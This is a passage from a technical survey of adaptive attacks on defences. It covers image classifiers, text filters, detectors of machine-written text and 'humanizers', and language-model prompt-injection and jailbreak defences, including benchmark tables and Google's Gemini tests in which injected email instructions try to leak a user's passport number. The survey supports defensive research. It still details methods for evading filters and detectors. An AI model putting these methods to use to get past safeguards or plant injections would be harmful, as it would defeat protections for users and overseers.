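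### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

In response to these failures, many researchers began to attack their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defence papers with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to represent a variety of ideas, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below what its authors had claimed. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones those researchers had tried.

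One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is informative only very close to the image. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. They had tested it with examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that transferred examples often fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. At each step of their own attack, they estimated an average gradient from 20,000 random points around the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

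Another defence, a detector called The Odds are Odd, rejects images whose logits change too much when it adds random noise. It was well suited to the attacks it was first tested on, because they leave traces it can detect. PGD, the repeated gradient attack, continues until the classifier is unusually confident in the wrong answer. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just past the decision boundary, where noise can easily change the classification back. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the target image until its logits matched. The detection rate, originally reported as 71.4%, fell to 17% under this attack, and to zero once the attack also averaged over the noise.

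Some defences seemed robust only because numerical problems hindered the attacks used to test them. One defence combined several networks through an error-correcting code. It applied an exponential function and later took logarithms, which made the gradients unstable. Removing these unnecessary steps, choosing a different loss and restarting the attack several times lowered accuracy under attack from a reported 57% to under 5%.

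Twelve of the thirteen defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply to the first message. Tramèr and colleagues blame the weakness of the earlier tests partly on researchers who reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own, which can leave the attack effectively static.

### Warning signs in an evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

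- **One step beats many.** An attack that can take many steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. If it doesn't, it is probably stuck.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** An attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them. Examples transferred from another model cut thermometer encoding's accuracy to 67%, while its authors' white-box attack left it at 80%.
- **Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success.** An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with anything, including a plain grey square.
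- **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** In one of the thirteen defences, a few thousand random changes per image brought accuracy on digits below 50%.
- **A larger budget doesn't help.** Success should rise as the attacker gets more freedom.

The error-correcting defence clearly showed the third sign. The paper proposing it reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. The paper presented the fall in accuracy up to that point as evidence of real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues saw that accuracy should have fallen to almost nothing, so they looked for the fault.

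An evaluation can be wrong without showing any of these signs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a longer checklist but calls its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting adversarial examples in a modified version of the defence and testing whether the attack used in the evaluation can find them. If it can't, its failure against the original defence is little evidence that the defence is robust. Even if it finds them, a better attack may still exist.

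### Why the pattern recurs, and what it doesn't prove

The attacker acts after the defenders have finalised and published their defence, and can study the paper and often the code. Because the attacker needs only one attack that works, the defenders have to anticipate every attack within their threat model. As Athalye and colleagues note, it doesn't help to assume that the attacker will run out of patience. A defence that takes ten seconds to break isn't meaningfully more robust than one that takes one second.

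Incentives probably make this worse. Each extra attack that researchers try on their own defence can only lower the robustness they report. Outsiders have little reason to check a single paper because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, researchers don't usually regard breaking one defence as a contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to break eight, ten or thirteen defences at once, and a mistaken claim can stand until someone finds enough other defences to break alongside it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models, where none of twelve defences withstood strong adaptive attacks.

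These results don't prove that every defence must fail. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims of two of the nine defences they examined, both of which were forms of adversarial training. They also left out two defences that came with proofs. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the ideas they attacked may have merit in another form. Their thirteen defences were a varied selection rather than a random sample, although they published every case they selected. The record is good reason to distrust a new defence whose only support is that its authors failed to break it, but weaker reason to distrust one that claims modest robustness and has survived years of attempts by other people.

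Most of these results also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker can see the model's weights. A mail provider that keeps its filter's weights secret faces a weaker attacker, but a defence that hides gradients would give it little extra protection, because the spammer already has no access to them.

### How much of this work a machine can do

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own careful analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can do that analysis. An agent that can write and run code receives the paper describing a defence, along with its code, and must produce images that fool the defended classifier.

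Carlini and colleagues built the test from 51 implementations of published defences. They had found 211 suitable papers with code, but couldn't get most of the code to run within a few hours. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose exercises are known defences rewritten to be as simple as possible. In March 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the defences from papers. The agent that did best on the defences from papers broke 21% of them, and 54% of the exercises.

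The version published later that year reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences, according to a summary of *AutoAdvExBench* on the conference's website. The final abstract gives 87% and 37% for the strongest group of agents combined. Two Claude models scored almost the same on the exercises, but one broke 13% of the real defences and the other 30%, which suggests that results on tidy code poorly predict results on real research code.

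Successful attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and a model might have been trained on them. This probably didn't inflate the early scores much, because giving the agents the attack paper hardly improved their results. Breaking an implementation also doesn't always refute the original paper, since some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated now looks too strong, though the 2025 agents still failed on most real defences. Newer models can probably do better than those scores suggest. In related work on language models, *Claudini* reports that AI agents given more than 30 existing attack methods devised better ones, with success rates of up to 80% against one safety model, compared with under 50% for earlier methods. If agents can do this reliably for image defences too, researchers will be able to run a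 serious adaptive attack on a defence before they publish it, and anyone who wants to break the defence will be able to do the same.

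## Defences for text classifiers and language-model filters under adaptive attack

A defence for a text classifier can undo an attacker's edits before the classifier processes the message, or reject messages that show signs of tampering. Either kind can do well against a fixed set of attacks but fail against an attacker who knows about the defence and switches to an edit it doesn't cover. The filters that developers now put around language models have the same problem, and researchers have tested them much harder.

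### Undoing the edits

A spelling corrector replaces any word that isn't in its dictionary with the closest one that is, so "prizze" becomes "prize" before the text reaches the classifier. The attacker can respond with misspellings that the corrector repairs wrongly. For example, "owered", a misspelling of "lowered" that misled the news classifier in HotFlip, is one letter away from "lowered", "powered", "towered" and "cowered". A corrector that ignores the rest of the sentence can only guess among them. How often the attack works depends on how well the corrector uses context.

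Invisible and look-alike characters are easier to undo, because each usually has only one sensible replacement. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, reports that cleaning up these characters before classification made them harmless to its detector. Paraphrasing did the most damage. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, so the evaluation was static.

Synonym encoding gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same embedding. If "prize", "award" and "reward" share a cluster, swapping them doesn't change the embeddings the classifier receives. Hauser and colleagues say that the method works well but limits what the network can express. A classifier that can't tell "good" from "excellent" will struggle to predict a star rating. The designer also has to decide where each cluster ends, because "award" is close to "grant" and "grant" is close to "allow", but "award"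 and "allow" mean different things. An attacker can swap similar words that fall in different clusters, add words instead of replacing them, or misspell a word so that it falls outside its cluster. These weaknesses follow from the design, but no adaptive test here shows how much they matter.

Hauser and colleagues' own defence makes eight copies of a text with random synonym swaps and adds up the classifier's outputs over them. It needs no fixed clusters, but it does need a classifier trained on such swaps. Without that training, the random copies cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 10.3% but also lowered accuracy on normal text from 94.6% to 87.9%. With the training, accuracy was 93.8%. The defence has not yet been tested against an adaptive attacker, who could look for swaps that work across many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did with images.

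### Looking for signs of tampering

A filter can flag messages that contain unusually rare words, on the theory that an attacker looking for a synonym will often have to use an uncommon one. Chiang and Lee (2022) tested a related signal in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*. They turned each text into word counts that gave extra weight to rare words, then compared it with the average of the training data. By this measure, texts altered by TextFooler and three similar attacks looked much like normal ones, because the attacks had changed fewer than a quarter of the words. A filter that examines words one at a time might still catch a very odd one. But an attacker can exclude rare words from the candidates, and Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did best with common words.

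Chiang and Lee found a better signal in the classifier's confidence, which tended to be lower on adversarial examples. One likely reason is that these attacks, like the smallest-change attacks on images, stop just past the decision boundary. Their evaluation was also static, using adversarial examples that other researchers had already generated. An attacker who knows about the check can keep swapping words until the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

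Other filters measure perplexity, the gauge of unpredictable text from the backdoor experiments. Its formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it))

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the text's perplexity is 4.6. Replacing the last token with one that has a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 46.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a perplexity filter against prompt injections aimed at Google's language model. They set the threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, a rate they already considered high. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though they had not designed the attacks to evade the filter. Two of their three attack methods produce ordinary sentences, which don't have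 unusually high perplexity. The filter should help mainly against the third, which produces strings of random-looking tokens, so an attacker can evade the filter by writing normally.

Developers can also train a classifier on known attacks. Hauser and colleagues say that early attempts brought only minor gains because the attacks were too slow to generate enough examples. They instead trained on random word swaps, which are faster to generate, and cut TextFooler's success rate on short Yelp reviews from 90% to 30%. TextFooler could query the retrained model, but Hauser and colleagues didn't redesign the attack to exploit the new training. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that training on a fixed set of attacks fails once the attacker adapts, and that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks throughout training.

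### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text have been through several rounds of attack and defence in commercial use. Some, such as DetectGPT, look for text that a language model finds unusually predictable, the opposite of what the filter above looks for. Others are classifiers trained on human and machine writing. Schools use detectors to check essays, and some marketers worry that search engines use them to find machine-written blog posts.

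Paraphrasing was an early and effective attack on detectors of machine-generated text. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), Krishna and colleagues found in 2023 that rewriting text with a model called DIPPER lowered DetectGPT's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. They proposed that companies running language models store all the text their models generate and compare suspicious texts with it. With 15 million stored texts, this method detected 80–97% of paraphrased texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. It doesn't work if the writer uses a model whose owner keeps no such store.

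Companies then began to sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine-written text so that detectors accept it as human. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasers for Pangram Labs, which sells a detector. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a rival detector, GPTZero, caught 99.7% of ordinary machine-written essays but only 60.0% of humanized ones. The paraphraser DIPPER also reduced detection of Google's SynthID watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, from 87.6% to 5.4%.

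Masrour and colleagues retrained their own detector with humanized text as 0.68% of the training data. They humanized both human and machine writing but kept the original labels, so that the detector would learn to ignore the humanizer's marks instead of treating them as a sign of machine authorship. They used only the better humanizers, because the poor ones caused too many false positives. They then trained a language model to evade the new detector, which they report remained fairly robust. This test was adaptive, but their company was testing its own product.

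Pangram's developers trained their detector without text from base models, which are language models before the extra training that turns them into assistants. They considered such text low in quality and rarely used. A year later, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, had the base and assistant versions of Llama-3-8B continue sentences written by people. Pangram gave the base model's text a 98.8% probability of being human, and the assistant's text 17.1%. GPTZero gave 96.7% and 30.3%. If Pangram was still trained without base-model text, that may explain part of the difference.

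Xu and colleagues turned this into an attack. They had an assistant model paraphrase 11,757 human-written passages, then lightly trained a base model to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. As they ran a machine-written text through this model up to ten times, both detectors rated it steadily more human, though its meaning could drift further with each pass. The attack doesn't query the detectors, so limiting queries can't stop it.

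Results from later in 2026 vary widely. *IdeaLens* reports that attacks and humanizers lowered the detection rate of the current Pangram 4 by an average of only 4.9 percentage points, compared with 42.6 for another detector, EditLens-3B. Pangram 4 also flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019, before ChatGPT existed. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that a humanizer from Undetectable AI reduced Pangram's average score to 0.03–0.04. Pangram and GPTZero also agreed much less about which texts looked machine-written after humanizing, with their correlation falling from 0.74 to 0.19.

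*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), a public comparison of 11 humanizers from October 2026, reports that seven commercial detectors gave Undetectable AI's output an average probability of only 0.13 of being human-written. The best tool, WriteHuman, scored 0.96. Differing results from separate tests don't necessarily conflict, because the texts, the detectors and probably the versions of the tools were different. A detection rate for "humanized text" is therefore hard to interpret unless the humanizer and the date are given.

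Free detectors did much worse. Wang and colleagues rewrote US government texts with an open humanizer and set each detector's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Four detectors caught between 5% and 20% of the rewrites. RADAR caught the fewest, although its developers had trained it against a paraphraser. Jev, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked who had written each text, caught 57%. The researchers had set the thresholds using the test texts, so a real user couldn't count on the same rates. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals machine-written.

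Simple paraphrasing can now make machine-written text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that light rewriting by a small language model could do this by adding that model's own patterns. Heavier rewriting still lowered one detector's catch rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. More effective attacks use a detector to guide the rewriting. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) found that text rewritten this way also fooled other detectors, usually with little loss of quality. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes an entry in a contest against unseen detectors. Its language model, trained to fool a surrogate detector, succeeded mainly by using simpler language. Rewrites by the tool Undetectable AI also used fewer long words.

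A detector could paraphrase every text before scoring it, since the attacker doesn't control the paraphrased version. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this defence using AUROC, the probability that a random machine-written text gets a higher score than a random human one. Paraphrasing lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 because it replaced much of the evidence about who wrote the original.

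Evading detection often damages the text. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 11 commercial humanizers changed or dropped a number or name in at least 20% of the documents that contained one. These errors matter little to someone filling a website with junk, but a shop can't use a product page with the wrong price.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language-model defences mostly deal with prompt injection or with jailbreaks, in which users word a request so that the model ignores its developer's restrictions. Many developers had tested theirs on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that they hadn't adapted to the defence. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked twelve such defences adaptively. The defences fall into four groups:

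- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a passage optimised to resist jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that block suspicious text.
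- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel has a model read the text and repeat a secret key, and treats failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the task a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same action again, the retrieved text probably caused it.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker, choosing the ones most likely to work against each defence. All four propose an attack, observe how well it does, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. The first uses gradients. The second is a language model that learns from rewards. The third is an automated search, in which one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another scores the results from 1 to 10. The fourth consists of people, more than 500 of whom joined an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

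The table lists the defences tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles email, calendars and files that may contain injected instructions. The second column gives the share of normal tasks the agent completed, and the others give attack success rates.

| Defence | Normal tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
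|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so the model would have looked perfectly safe in a static evaluation. The researchers also combined the two prompting defences with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 4% against Prompt Sandwiching, while the adaptive search succeeded 99% of the time against both.

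PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but the agent completed only about half as many normal tasks with it. Many successful injections contained nothing openly harmful, so a detector would have to flag a lot of legitimate text to catch them.

The defences tested on other benchmarks did no better. The attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every test against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. MELON depends on the attacker not knowing about its second run. With Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON. When the researchers provided one, the search found instructions that took effect only in the first run and succeeded 95% of the time.

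The contestants beat every challenge in the contest. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of them could try each scenario, whereas the search ran once with up to 800 queries. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

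### How realistic the attackers were

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power because its aim is to test whether the defences can be broken, not how much of it an attack needs. When the search attacked the detectors, it also received their confidence scores, which a company can hide.

However, when the search succeeded against one of these defences, the median number of queries to the first success was only between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model. The contestants didn't know which defences they faced, or whether there were any. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, later trained an attacker that saw only the defended model's outputs, and report that leading defences were still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

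The contest also shows how many attempts fail. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, an attacker who could make 500 would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

An attacker whose account was blocked after ten attempts would have a 4% chance of succeeding. A weak defence can therefore be worth having if the company can also notice and stop repeated attempts, though this is harder when the attacker can practise on a copy of the system. The researchers say that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a larger defence.

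They also claim that prompting defences made models no more robust. This fits most of their results, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They believe a bigger budget would raise the success rate against this model, but they didn't test that.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how the company tests its own models. In their tests, an attacker puts instructions in an email or calendar event to try to make Gemini pass on a private detail, such as the user's passport number. The best attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences more than 70% of the time in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to make.

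Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three automated attack methods, first with attacks made for the undefended model and then with attacks optimised against each defence. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations, and the original attacks did better in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the optimisation a poor signal without making the model safer, much as obfuscated gradients do in image classifiers. An evaluation that includes only adaptive attacks can therefore also make a defence look stronger than it is.

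Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. Attacks made for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks optimised against Gemini 2.5 did much better. The most effective method succeeded 53.6% of the time through email, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0, and 94.6% of the time through calendar events, down from 100%. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The training worked best against attacks that used random-looking tokens, which no longer succeeded at all through calendar events. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

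Shi and colleagues found that a written warning helped more than the training did. They placed an instruction not to reveal private information after the untrusted text, and the most effective attack then succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. This looks much better than the prompting defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but the task was narrower, and the warning named the one thing the attacker wanted. The warning would also block users who had a good reason to share their details. Shi and colleagues suspect it would work less well against more complex attacks. They also tested the models without the other safeguards in Google's products, so a real attack might succeed less often.

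### Defences with adaptive tests from the start

By 2026, some researchers were including an adaptive attacker in the design of their defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes RETA, which first trains an attacker to find varied attacks that work, then trains the model to complete the user's task despite them. Without this variety, the model could learn to resist one kind of attack very well but remain vulnerable to others. For *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model instead of relying only on attacks made for other models.

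Checks outside the model may hold up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine defence configurations against an AI attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The attacker tried to make a model reveal secrets from its instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, and it let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

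If those attacks had been independent, we could say with 95% confidence that the leak rate was below about 0.02%. They weren't independent, because the attacker built on earlier attempts, and a different attacker might find a weakness that this one missed. The task also suits a simple check because the operator knows exactly what the secrets are, whereas a filter for manipulated product text has no fixed string to look for.

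Other outside checks control what an AI agent does, for example by refusing to send an email to an address the user didn't approve. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such checks against an attacker who knows the rules and can also try to trick the user into approving an action. In June 2026, it described the checks' resistance to a strong, optimised attack as still unknown.

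## Defences that hold within stated limits, and what they cost

Adversarial training held up against Athalye and colleagues' attacks. Like defences with mathematical proofs, it starts from a stated set of changes that the attacker may make. Neither kind of defence is guaranteed to work against changes outside that set, and both reduce accuracy or usefulness, or need more computing time.

### Training on the worst permitted change

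Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples made in a single step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into one optimisation problem with two nested parts:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, and the other symbols are as before. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, usually with projected gradient descent. The outer step holds that change fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its correct label. Suppose a photograph has a loss of 0.1, but the inner step finds a version with a loss of 2.3. Ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights for this photograph,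 whereas adversarial training adjusts them to lower the loss of 2.3. The new weights have new weak points, so the attack has to run again each time the photograph comes up in training.

If the inner step always found the true maximum, a low training loss would prove that no permitted change could fool the model on its training images, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find it. Mądry and colleagues restarted gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

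Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. In late 2020, the same method scored 44.04% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Losing two points under a stronger test is a good result compared with the defences that fell from 50% or more to zero. An undefended model on the same leaderboard had 94.78% accuracy on ordinary photographs and 0.00% under attack.

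Progress since then has been steady but slow. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 models on RobustBench in July 2026 and compared them with undefended classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each dataset. The limit is the most any pixel value may change, on a scale of 255 brightness levels.

| Dataset | Limit | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy | Best undefended model |
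|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 levels | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 levels | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 levels | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the defended model makes 6.4 mistakes per 100 ordinary photographs and the best undefended one makes 0.5. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models were less accurate on ordinary photographs, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. Because AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every model, RobustBench restricts which kinds of defence it accepts, but an attack designed for one particular model could still lower that model's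 score.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that running ten attack steps on each training image, as researchers commonly do, makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. The paper's best CIFAR-10 model learned from 300 million synthetic images, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train and reached 74% accuracy under attack. By the paper's rule of thumb, training a language model with 6.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of text takes about 4 × 10²² operations, only about 40 times as many, even though CIFAR-10 images measure just 32 by 32 pixels.

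Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much this approach could gain from more computing power. Projected accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer looked like their original class. Part of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy therefore comes from these flawed images. Word-swap attacks have the same flaw when they change what a sentence means.

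### Why the protection doesn't carry over

A model that withstands small changes to every pixel can still fail when a few pixels change a lot. Two invented linear classifiers show why. Each has a margin of 1 on some image, so it gives the wrong label if an attacker lowers its score by more than 1. The first gives 1,000 pixels a weight of 0.01 each, and the second gives 20 pixels a weight of 0.2 each.

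| Attacker's permitted change | Effect on the spread-out model | Effect on the concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Every input by 0.03 | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3 | 20 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.12 |
| Any 20 inputs by 1 | 20 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.2 | 20 × 0.2 × 1 = 4 |

Training against the first kind of change favours the concentrated model because its weights have a smaller sum. However, the second kind of change easily makes that model misclassify text.

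Real models behave in much the same way. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested five CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench trained to resist small changes to every pixel. When the paper's attack could set any 20 of the 1,024 pixels freely, these models' accuracy fell to between 3.1% and 8.5%. Two models trained specifically against changes to a few pixels kept 34.8% and 58.0%, though both had scored at least 75% against the type of attack used in their training.

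Training on several kinds of change at once helps less than one might expect. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, making a model more robust to one kind must make it less robust to another. Their network trained against three kinds on handwritten digits, a usually easy dataset, was only 50% accurate under attack, partly because misleading gradients weakened the attacks used in training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on ImageNet photographs and found that training against elastic distortion sometimes made a model less robust to other types.

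Spam filters have the same problem, but the changes they must handle are messier. Salman and colleagues found that their retrained filter handled inserted spaces but not look-alike characters.

### Certificates from random noise

Certified robustness replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists within the stated set. For large image classifiers, the main method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If the most common label has probability *p*, that label can't change as long as the attacker moves the image by less than:

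*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius *R* is 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

The proof considers the least favourable classifier that would give the label 90% of the time. Its decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. For 90% of the noisy copies to fall on the right side, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations from that surface. Moving the image by that distance puts it on the surface, where the copies split evenly. With any other classifier that starts at 90%, the label's share of the copies would fall more slowly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*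 (2019) shows that no larger radius can be proved from the probabilities alone. If the runner-up label's probability is also known, the formula becomes (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)). A runner-up at 2% would raise the radius in the example to 0.83.

Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker who spreads the change evenly across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can move each value by only 0.64/√3,072, or about 3 of the 255 brightness levels. RobustBench allows changes of 8 levels, which would need a radius of 1.74.

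Larger radii require more computation, because the defender can only estimate *p* by sampling noisy copies, each of which takes a full run of the model. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual procedure. The defender uses one batch of copies to find the most common label and a separate batch to calculate a lower bound on its probability at a chosen confidence level. If 1,000 copies all agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 at *σ* = 0.5. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.60, still short of 1.74.

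More noise gives a larger radius for the same *p*, but it also hides detail, so *p* and ordinary accuracy fall. Even so, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), smoothing made certification possible for ImageNet models, which earlier methods couldn't handle. A certificate shows only that a label is stable, not that it is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose label is both correct and proven not to change.

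### Proofs for word swaps

A certificate for text usually covers a list of permitted word swaps, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way pixel brightness can. Even a short list produces too many versions of a message to check one by one. If a message has 20 words and each has six options (the original and five synonyms), there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which would take a computer about 116 years to classify at a million per second.

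Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, covered all the versions at once with interval bounds. The method records the lowest and highest value that each number in the calculation could take, and carries these ranges through to the output. The simplest case is a linear filter like the one from earlier in this report, with a bias of −1.5 and these invented weights:

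| Word in the message | Permitted options and weights | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| prize | prize 2.1, reward 1.6, award 1.2 | 1.2 |
| claim | claim 1.4, collect 0.9 | 0.9 |
| now | now 0.3, today 0.1 | 0.1 |

The lowest possible score is 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.1 − 1.5 = 0.7, or a 67% probability of spam. This single sum proves that all 12 versions of the message stay above the 50% threshold. For the 20-word message, the filter would look up 120 weights instead of classifying 3.7 quadrillion sentences.

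In a neural network, the ranges grow wider than they need to be. Suppose one unit outputs *a* and another outputs 1 − *a*, with *a* between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two separately and gives a range from 0 to 2. After several layers, the range can be too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues countered this by training the network to keep its worst-case bound low. On long film reviews, their models were 75% accurate when an attacker chose the word swaps, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on randomly swapped text. The 75% comes from a search for harmful swaps, so the certified accuracy can't be higher.

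Interval bounds depend on the network's design and become loose in deep models such as BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead adapts randomised smoothing to words. The method randomly replaces words with listed synonyms, classifies many such copies of the text and takes the most common label. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with BERT.

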